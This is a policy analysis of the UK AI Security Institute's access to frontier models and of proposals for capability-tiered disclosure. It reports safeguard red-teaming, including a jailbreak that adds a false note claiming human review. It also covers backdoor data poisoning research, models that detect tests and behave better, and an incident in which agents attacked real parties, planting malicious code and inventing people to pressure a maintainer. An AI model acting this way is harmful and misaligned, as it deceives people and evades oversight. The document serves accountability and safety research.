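In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new Labour government's plans for Parliament, repeated the intention but did not name a bill.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law would come within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. Binding agreements would have given the government a right to information. Arm's-length status would have made it harder for ministers to redirect or close the institute, but would not have given it any power over companies.

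Neither happened. Kyle later spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but he left the department in September 2025 without introducing one. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026, which was a step away from arm's-length status.

Pressure for a law built up anyway. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records a peer urging the government to put its AI principles on a statutory footing and citing the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was out of step with public attitudes. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for an oversight body "with teeth" covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for companies that develop AI as well as those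 that deploy it (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

Ministers became vaguer about legislation as calls for it grew. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Around the same time, he told an audience at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reason was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". Even if Narayan were right about copyright, a rule on training models in Britain would not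 give the government any information about models that companies train in America and sell to British customers.

### Objections to a statute

Narayan's complaint about "static" rules is fair when applied to a law that fixes tests or thresholds in its text. The Tony Blair Institute instead proposes a narrow bill that ministers would bring into force in stages, with the technical details, including thresholds, model access and reporting formats, settled outside the act. The committee also wrote that regulation would have to become more flexible. It suggested a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would not need rewriting each time a new kind of model appeared. The drawback of this flexibility is that a company would not know from the act alone what it had to disclose, and Parliament would have less control over what officials later demanded.

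A law might also lead companies to disclose only what it requires. This loss would be hard to detect, because there would be no record of what companies would otherwise have told officials. But some companies already disclose less than a statutory minimum would require, so officials would learn more from them even if they learned less from the most open companies. Which effect is larger depends on how much the open companies now share beyond what a law would require, and very little of that is public. If the worst risks come from the least cooperative developer, raising the minimum is probably worth some loss of candour from the others.

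As of 7 December, the government does not seem to have published a formal reply to the November report. It normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a reply would be due around 18 January 2027. But Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, indicated the government's view fairly clearly on 6 December, when he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The committee had itself written that no single approach would be sufficient, and that Britain might need five together, including criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

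Reynolds's more serious objection was that Britain might legislate and then lose access to the frontier models. He told the BBC that no country could pass such a law alone, and rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, as Constantin reported. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether a developer would accept those terms or leave depends on how much it values British customers. The committee conceded that most of the leading developers are in America and China, outside British jurisdiction.

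The objection is much weaker against some of the committee's other proposals. A testing duty could delay a launch, which gives a company a reason to release its model elsewhere first. Requiring companies to report incidents after they happen would not delay a launch, and neither would protecting engineers in London who report them. California and the European Union already require some incident reporting, so a matching British duty would add little to companies' existing obligations.

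## The case for disclosure that increases with capability

Under a middle position, what a developer discloses would depend on what its models can do and how fast they are improving. Governments would ask for little while models were weak or progress was slow, and for more as models became more capable or progress sped up. They would first seek developers' agreement to each increase, and legislate if developers refused.

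Disclosure that increases with capability is proportionate because information about AI becomes more valuable to a government as AI becomes more dangerous. Officials could do little with a detailed report on a chatbot that can't help anyone attack a hospital, and the report would still take up staff time and might leak. An equally detailed report on a model that could break into the hospital's network by itself would be worth that time and risk.

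Anthropic's advice to legislators has already moved toward requirements that increase with capability. Its paper *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* recommended light, flexible rules for only the largest developers, partly because evaluation methods go out of date within months. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a progression from transparency and independent evaluation to giving government the power to block dangerous deployments. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the risks had previously been too unclear for precise regulation. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he thought the disruption that Claude Mythos Preview caused in cybersecurity had changed that.

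Steps agreed in advance may also be easier to negotiate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested in August 2026 that concrete thresholds could help people compromise when they disagree about how much AI research will speed up. It was discussing thresholds for slowing research, but the point applies at least as well to disclosure, which burdens companies less. Someone who expects progress to stall gives up very little by promising to report a speed-up.

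### A pilot scheme for Britain

*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a 2023 post by Mulani and Whittlestone on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, described a voluntary pilot. It drew on interviews with researchers, civil servants and company staff. The post appeared in the same week that three companies promised the British government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that early access alone would give ministers enough warning.

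Companies would send "training run reports" to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which was then the government's AI policy unit. The first part of each report would cover capabilities: the model's intended uses, every evaluation the company had run and its results, and who had carried out the tests. The second would cover computing power: the number of operations, the training time, and the type, number and location of the chips. Only models that used an unusual amount of computing power or had unusually general abilities would need a report.

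A company would file reports before training, periodically during it, and before and after deployment, each fuller than the last. Ideally, the government would get at least a month's notice of both training and deployment. The paper argued that access to a finished model couldn't replace these reports, because they would arrive earlier and include results from tests that officials couldn't run.

The unit would have had just one policy manager and two technical experts. Only a few trusted officials would have seen unredacted reports, and a protocol agreed with the companies would have set out who could pass on each item and for what purpose. Regulators, standards bodies and security advisers would have received recommendations based on the reports.

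Mulani and Whittlestone worried that a company expecting to report bad results might stop running the tests that produce them. They suggested assurances about how officials would use the information, and possibly protection from liability. Participants in a more recent workshop, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), also favoured safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of a problem if they report it early.

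The pilot had only one threshold, so a company whose next model was far more dangerous than its last would have filed the same kind of report for both. The authors expected the scheme to cover more types of information over time, but they didn't say what should prompt each addition.

### What the public should learn before training

The pilot was almost entirely confidential. In his January 2025 paper, Belfield asked which facts companies could also tell the public before a training run. He was most confident that a company could announce which internal teams and outside bodies would test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. Companies already publish much of this afterwards, and announcing it early would let readers check whether the company had tested the model as planned.

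He would share security details only with governments, but saw a good case for publishing the computing cluster's location unless that made an attack more likely. He argued that the location will become harder to hide anyway, because satellite images can show gas turbines and power connections.

Belfield did not decide whether companies should disclose training dates, computing power, training data and expected capability. Schools and job centres could prepare for a new model if they knew when to expect it, but a competitor could use the same date to launch first. He did argue that competition law is no excuse for silence, because companies don't break it by telling the public or a government what they couldn't safely tell rivals in private.

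Proportionality could help settle these cases. The Seoul commitments already call for weighing commercial secrecy against the benefit of disclosure to society, and that benefit increases with the model's capabilities. A company could reasonably keep the training dates of a modest model secret, but the public would have a much stronger claim to know when to expect one that might help criminals attack hospitals.

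### Thresholds in companies' own policies

Most developers with safety frameworks already tie precautions to capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which included capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). OpenAI's framework has two levels. A "High" model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it without sufficient safeguards. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI promises safeguards even during development.

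Few of these thresholds commit a company to telling a government anything. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed it to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share information" with the authorities if a model reached a threshold and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. DeepMind would judge for itself whether its precautions had dealt with the risk, and if it decided they had, it would have nothing to report. xAI wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat. In the passages on accountability that METR quotes, OpenAI promises public summaries and some outside testing but doesn't mention notifying governments, and Amazon promises a report to its own senior executives.

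Anthropic has since dropped its promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) relies mainly on publication. Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. Officials can read the same redacted documents as the public. Anthropic does promise to inform policymakers directly in one case. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, the company would tell them which routes to such a weapon worried it most and how to detect them early.

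Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it goes on sale. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing has changed and the risks remain acceptable. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law requiring every developer to state in its framework when it will notify federal authorities (*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, 2026).

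### Level and speed

All the thresholds described so far depend on what a model can do. A government could also set a trigger that takes effect when models improve faster than some baseline, however capable they are. Officials can use a model's capabilities to judge which harms are possible now, and the rate of improvement would help them estimate how long they have before the next harm becomes possible.

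Suppose that models will be able to carry out some dangerous task once the length of the tasks they can complete has doubled three more times. If each doubling takes eight months, officials have two years to prepare, but if it takes two months, they have only six months. A health service that needs a year to improve its defences could wait for a late warning based on the models' level of capability in the first case, but in the second it would need to be told how fast that capability was growing.

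Anthropic's policy uses both kinds of trigger for automated AI research. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, which is a test of level. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at double the previous rate, or two years' progress in one, plausibly because of automation. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold combined improvement. Because the gains multiply, two years' progress in one would be about an 81-fold improvement.

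Whether a speed trigger is met depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not be met if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate was constant or falling. If AI doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, the threshold would not be met, but a government would probably still want to know, because the shortage might end.

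Computing power is easier to use as a trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. But ARI points out that more efficient algorithms may eventually let developers match today's frontier models with less computing power. It wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

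### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below only illustrates how these triggers could fit together. The month's notice comes from Mulani and Whittlestone, the four-day deadline from ARI's proposal, and the doubled rate of progress from Anthropic.

| Step | Trigger | What the developer shares | With whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It plans a training run above 10²⁶ operations | Dates, computing power, expected capabilities and testing plans | AISI in confidence; testing plans also go to the public | A month before training, with an update a month before release |
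| 2 | It can't rule out that a model is close to a threshold in its safety framework, or AISI's tests suggest that it is | Full test results, details of safeguards, and access to the model with and without them | AISI and security agencies; a summary goes to the public at release | Within five working days, and always before release |
| 3 | A model crosses a threshold, or an unreleased model starts doing large-scale research on its own | How the company uses the model, who oversees it and what has gone wrong | AISI and security agencies | Within four working days, then every quarter |
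| 4 | Progress reaches, or the developer expects it to reach, twice the earlier rate | Internal measures of progress and plans for the next training run | AISI, security agencies and named ministers | Within two working days, then every month |

Suppose a developer plans to start training on 1 June and tells AISI by 1 May. In August, a test suggests that the half-trained model might help a novice make a known chemical weapon, and the developer can't rule this out. AISI gets the results within a week and can start preparing its own tests while training continues. If the developer later starts using the model for its own research, it has four working days to report that, even if it never intends to sell the model. Step 4 depends on speed, so a developer could reach it before step 3.

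Developers should also submit fewer reports if progress slows. ARI's whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Developers would sign up to all four steps at once, before they knew which developer would reach the later steps first. The agreement would also have to define failure. For example, ministers might have to propose a legal duty for all developers if any of them refused a step or missed a deadline by a month. Deadlines make failure easier to recognise. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies have agreed with the US government to hire external auditors by 31 December. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, but a company that hasn't hired an auditor by that date will have broken it.

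### Developers measure themselves

The obvious weakness is that a developer could avoid further disclosure by deciding that it had not reached the next capability threshold. Anthropic has acknowledged a version of this problem in its old policy, under which reaching a higher threshold could mean very expensive precautions or even a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy. Williams and Freund welcomed the new risk reports but thought that without more outside review the company would be "grading its own homework".

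A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic added one for automated AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, replaced both parts with a single threshold in February 2026, and revised the definition in April and again in July. Anthropic had sensible reasons for at least some of these changes, and it says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But if a government had tied disclosure to this threshold, the company could have changed what it had to disclose four times in 21 months.

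A company has much less reason to cheat if a trigger leads only to a confidential report, because a report is far less of a burden than a pause. This works less well at step 2 of the ladder, where the company would also have to hand over a model without safeguards.

A better answer is to require a report whenever a company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, so that it can't avoid reporting by leaving a difficult question open. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

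Outsiders can also do some of the measuring. Under ARI's plan, government teams would test models against each developer's thresholds and permanent examiners would inspect its safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The tests could show that a company had crossed a threshold without acting, and the inspections could show that it had never run certain tests. AISI can already test models when companies cooperate, but it has no right to inspect. Step 3 would therefore depend largely on trusting the company in Britain, unless Parliament legislated.

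A company's own figures can be less reassuring than independent ones. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A government could require disclosure when either measurement reached the trigger, so that neither the company nor an outside tester could prevent disclosure alone.

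### Abrupt progress

Disclosure that increases with capability gives little warning if a model jumps from the lowest tier to the highest between two reports. IFP describes Claude Mythos as a significant jump in frontier models' cybersecurity capabilities, and considers a future in which jumps of that size come every week or even every day. Quarterly reports would then be almost useless. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments must know when to restrain AI development before anyone builds catastrophically dangerous systems, or systems that can automate AI research. It treats mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks as the minimum. On this view, a government that starts by asking for little will miss the period when the information would have been most useful.

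One reply is to set the early steps well below the point of danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which discusses a government-led project, recommends that a model should trigger a report at a level below the one where its risks become unacceptable. It is hard to know how far below. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer in its tests, but the company admitted in 2024 that its methods couldn't support confident predictions about such a buffer. Officials would have to set the early steps cautiously and accept false alarms, which seems tolerable at step 1, where a false alarm leads only to a confidential report.

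Reports could also be due after a set amount of growth instead of a set amount of time. Anthropic's earlier policies required a full assessment whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. They also set a time limit, which Anthropic lengthened from three months to six in October 2024. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's more recent example, it takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold. At 81-fold growth a year, it takes less than four months. Reports on this schedule would come twice as often when the pace of progress doubled, even if nobody declared a speed-up.

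If a new training method produced a sudden gain in capability that the developer did not expect, without using more computing power, none of this would catch it. Officials would depend on the developer to notice the gain and report it within days.

Abrupt progress is an even bigger problem for the plan to seek agreement first and legislate later. Labour promised a law in 2024 and had not introduced one by December 2026, so a government that waited for an agreement to fail could be years late. Parliament could instead legislate for the duties now and let ministers bring them into force if a developer refused a step. Companies that kept to the agreement would face no new obligations in the meantime, though they might be less candid with AISI if they knew the duties could soon take effect.

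## What voluntary cooperation has given the UK institute

The case for legal powers is weaker if AISI can already get what it needs by asking. Since 2023 developers have given AISI a good deal of access to their models, and some have explained in detail how they protect those models from misuse. There is much less public evidence that they have told it about their internal operations, such as what they plan to train next, how they use unreleased models or what has gone wrong.

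### The first bargain

At the Downing Street meeting in May 2023, Sunak persuaded OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise access to their models before release. He announced the deal in June as "early or priority access". Officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a small team in Downing Street still trying to work out what the phrase meant.

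Officials asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine how a model worked instead of just questioning it. The companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and if they gave the weights to one government, others would want them too. Officials soon realized they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

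Testing a model on its developer's computers created a different problem, because the company could watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to enter classified information. Its testers asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time, told TIME that a model that could give detailed advice about harmless viruses could do the same for dangerous ones.

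### Missing access in 2024

By the following spring, developers had not given AISI all the access they had promised. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, wrote in *Safety first?* (2024) that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it requested to their latest models before release. The report relied on press reports for this and did not name the three. Google may have been the exception, since three people later told TIME that AISI had tested its Gemini Ultra model before launch.

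The Commons science committee called for the government to name developers that had refused, but qualified the same reports with "if true". It also asked which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, whether developers had changed anything as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the responsible department did not reply when the magazine asked whether AISI had tested all the models it had been promised.

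Access improved later that year. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their releases. TIME reported that, in joint tests, a version of Claude did better than any other model the institutes had tested on software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards.

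These tests followed agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the American institute in August 2024, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Britain's own relationships and how much from American involvement. The public also learned the results late. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and AISI posted its account on 18 December.

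Google's record was uneven. It had given AISI earlier Gemini models, but in April 2025 it did not answer when asked whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro (Fortune, 2025). Google later said it had shared the model only after releasing it on 25 March. AISI could still find dangers then, but too late to warn Google before the public started using the model. Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments with this release (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

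### What OpenAI and Anthropic opened up

The best evidence for the voluntary approach comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. Both companies had given AISI far more access than a chat interface provides.

OpenAI's work with AISI began that May and concerned safeguards against biological misuse in two products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what AISI received:

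- prototypes of safeguards that the company had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of models, which lack some of the usual guardrails
- internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- the ability to have particular protections switched off, so that testers could attack the others separately

OpenAI also turned off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

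AISI's testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product. Others led it to fix how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the smaller models that screen for dangerous content. One group of faults let malicious material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned.

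Anthropic let testers try several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. The testers had versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) adds that they received details of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, and the specific requests the company wanted to block. They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew at once whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to succeeding.

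One simple attack could get material past the classifier entirely by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this weakness. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that the company restructured its safeguards against that whole class of attack. Anthropic's account combines the British and American findings, so it is unclear how many AISI made.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which faults to describe. However, the AI Security Institute confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. The accounts are good evidence that developers will voluntarily share sensitive information when it helps testers improve a product.

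Nearly all of that information was about safeguards. Neither company mentioned telling AISI about its next training run, its researchers' use of unreleased models or its internal estimates of progress. They may have done so separately, but the September accounts are not evidence that they did.

### Research agreements

AISI has a different kind of agreement with Google DeepMind. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, describes a research partnership with shared access to data and joint publications. He lists three subjects: monitoring a model's written reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its impact on the economy. Research on all three could help AISI understand models better, but he does not say that the partnership gave AISI any right to test a model before release, or which data the company would share.

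He also mentioned agreements between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. Each includes a commitment to work with AISI, which could mean anything from sharing a few papers to providing regular access to unreleased models.

Some of this joint research would have been difficult for AISI to do alone. AISI and Anthropic ran what Beaumont called the largest study to date of backdoor data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in training data to make the finished model misbehave in chosen circumstances. Such cooperation teaches officials about AI in general, and they may learn a good deal about a company from working beside its researchers, but it does not oblige the company to warn them about its next model.

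### What "more than 30 models" counts

As of TIME's January 2025 article, AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. Beaumont put the total at more than 30 in December 2025, and Narayan gave Parliament the same figure in April 2026.

The total is better evidence of the AI Security Institute's capacity than of developers' cooperation. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, including some open-source ones. The institute did not exist until 2023, so it must have tested the oldest of these after their release. It could have done some of that testing through an ordinary customer account or by downloading the weights. A count of tests completed before release would show much better what voluntary cooperation has achieved, but the government has not given one alongside the total.

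Narayan also told Parliament, in a written answer on Parallel Parliament, that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic support his claim about safeguards. They don't show how often findings lead to changes, or whether a developer has ever delayed a release because of a finding.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published an evaluation of the model's hacking abilities the same month. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

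AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely; if they were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

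British officials had a figure from their own experts within weeks of the announcement, and did not have to rely on Anthropic's description of its model. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

AISI could do this quickly because it had already built the tests and run them on earlier models. But officials could not learn from testing how Anthropic's own engineers were using the model or when to expect a stronger one.

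Access became less reliable that autumn. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, for the first time according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). In October, The Straits Times carried a report, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), that Washington had withdrawn a request that American developers withhold new models from AISI until release.

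### Developers missing from the record

*Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's public list of its work, includes no agreement with Meta, Amazon or Elon Musk's xAI. These companies may still have given AISI some access, because AISI uses code names for companies and for pre-release tests, and does not announce every test. But the published examples of voluntary cooperation come mainly from three or four companies.

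No Chinese developer appears as a partner either, but AISI has tested Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July 2026, AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment of another, Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models at cyber tasks.

These tests don't depend on the companies' goodwill, but they cover only released models. If a Chinese company trained a much more dangerous model and kept it for internal use, AISI would probably have to rely on intelligence agencies to find out about it.

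### How long a test takes

Even a developer that wants to cooperate may not give the AI Security Institute (AISI) enough time to test a model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes three tiers of testing. Light testing is mostly automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If it suggests a worrying increase in capability, AISI moves on to standard testing, which takes another week or two and involves more manual work and some attacks by experts. A significant jump in capability, or a concerning result from standard testing, leads to several weeks of intensive testing, which can include studies of whether people do dangerous tasks better with the model's help.

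If the last tier takes three weeks, putting a model through all three takes five to seven. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and had released Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, with Mythos 5 in between. That is an average of about eleven weeks between versions, so the full sequence would take up roughly half of each interval. AISI may have become faster since 2024, but its tests have also become longer, because measuring what agents can do now takes hours of computing time.

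AISI saves time by designing its experiments and drafting its reports before it receives a model. It has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version that closely resembles the one the company will release, but it is hard to know whether the two are similar enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that small changes to a product can override its safety features, so results for one version may not apply to the version customers use. A developer could exploit this deliberately, but routine last-minute changes could also make the results misleading.

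### How deep the access goes

In the same 2024 post, AISI said that for good tests it needed helpful-only models, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, a way to fine-tune models, regular technical discussions and the results of the developer's own tests. By September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were providing helpful-only models, adjustable safeguards and frequent discussions. Neither mentioned letting AISI fine-tune models. This access matters because a little extra training can bring out abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning.

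There is no agreement on how much access is enough. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers see only a model's answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal signals. White-box access includes the weights, the design, the training data and the records of development. The paper notes that the EU's code of practice promises outside evaluators "sufficient access" without defining it. A British law with similar wording would leave companies and officials to argue over how much access is sufficient.

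AISI has seen classifiers' scores and monitors' reasoning, which ordinary users can't, but no leading American developer is publicly reported to have given it weights or training data. Irving told TIME that, with the access AISI then had, some experiments could be done only inside the companies. He did not rule out requesting weights again if AISI built a team that could use them. "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access," he said.

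### Security on both sides

Developers have good reasons to limit access. RUSI identifies seven security risks, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login details, and access that continues after a test has finished. Deeper access generally gives a thief more to take. RUSI drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the work. The study covers private evaluators, not government regulators, so its ratings may not fit AISI exactly, though stolen login details would be just as dangerous in a government office.

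AISI restricts information to named staff who need it and uses code names to stop word of a test from spreading. It also has to keep its test questions secret from the companies, so that nobody can train a model to answer them. The 2023 promise not to keep logs helps, although AISI would struggle to check that a company had honoured the promise.

The models may also learn about their testers. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent inside a closed test environment worked out AISI's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research schedule, even though AISI had tried to prevent this. A model that detects a government test may behave better than usual, which would make the results less reliable even if both sides had acted in good faith.

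### AISI's own incident

The failure AISI disclosed in August 2026 resulted partly from the access it had gained. AISI had given the agents internet access, and it had turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

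AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. About one in five of the Mythos 5 runs involved unauthorised action, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere, partly because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

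The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when a general security alert flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring these evaluations as they ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

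AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, before disclosing the incident publicly, and contacted others whom the agents had affected. It named the models, described its own mistakes and published a technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long. It also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In 2023, the government suggested what companies should record about incidents, and this covers most of it.

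The disclosure makes it easier for AISI to ask developers to do the same. Anthropic said it planned to do its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts. But the case is weaker evidence that organisations will report failures nobody else can see. GitHub had records of the agents' activity, and at least one member of the public had examined the malicious code, so AISI could not have counted on keeping the incident secret. If a developer's agent misbehaved entirely inside the company, nobody outside would have seen it.

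AISI also decided for itself when to publish and what to include. It said that METR would carry out an independent review, though the two were still working out its scope. If the review is thorough and METR publishes it, AISI will have accepted more outside scrutiny of its failure than it can require of any developer.

### What outsiders cannot check

The table compares what AISI might want from developers with what developers or the government have publicly confirmed, or journalists have reported. It leaves out published model documentation, which anyone can read.

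| What AISI could ask for | Published examples |
|---|---|
| Access before release | Google's Gemini Ultra; OpenAI's o1 and GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Models without safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Details of how safeguards work | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Confidential incident reports | None found |
| Information about internal use | Tests of companies' internal monitors, but no details of how much work their AI systems do |
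| Internal measures of progress | None found |
| Plans for training runs | None found |

The empty rows don't prove that AISI received nothing, because a company that shared its training schedule in confidence would expect AISI not to disclose it. When AISI's directors told the prime minister that AI was speeding up AI development, they may have been relying partly on private evidence. But supporters of the voluntary approach can't count private disclosures as successes unless someone independent can confirm them.

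Most of the agreements' terms are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how many days' notice a company owes AISI, whether it may refuse a particular test, or whether AISI needs permission to publish an unfavourable result. TIME reported that, for reasons of security and intellectual property, AISI often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them. Those are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold the date AISI received a model that is already on sale.

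AISI's dependence on the companies gives it another reason to be discreet. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. If AISI named a developer that had refused access, as MPs wanted in 2024, it might embarrass the company into cooperating or lose access to the company's next model as well.

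## Whether developers disclose what is costly to them

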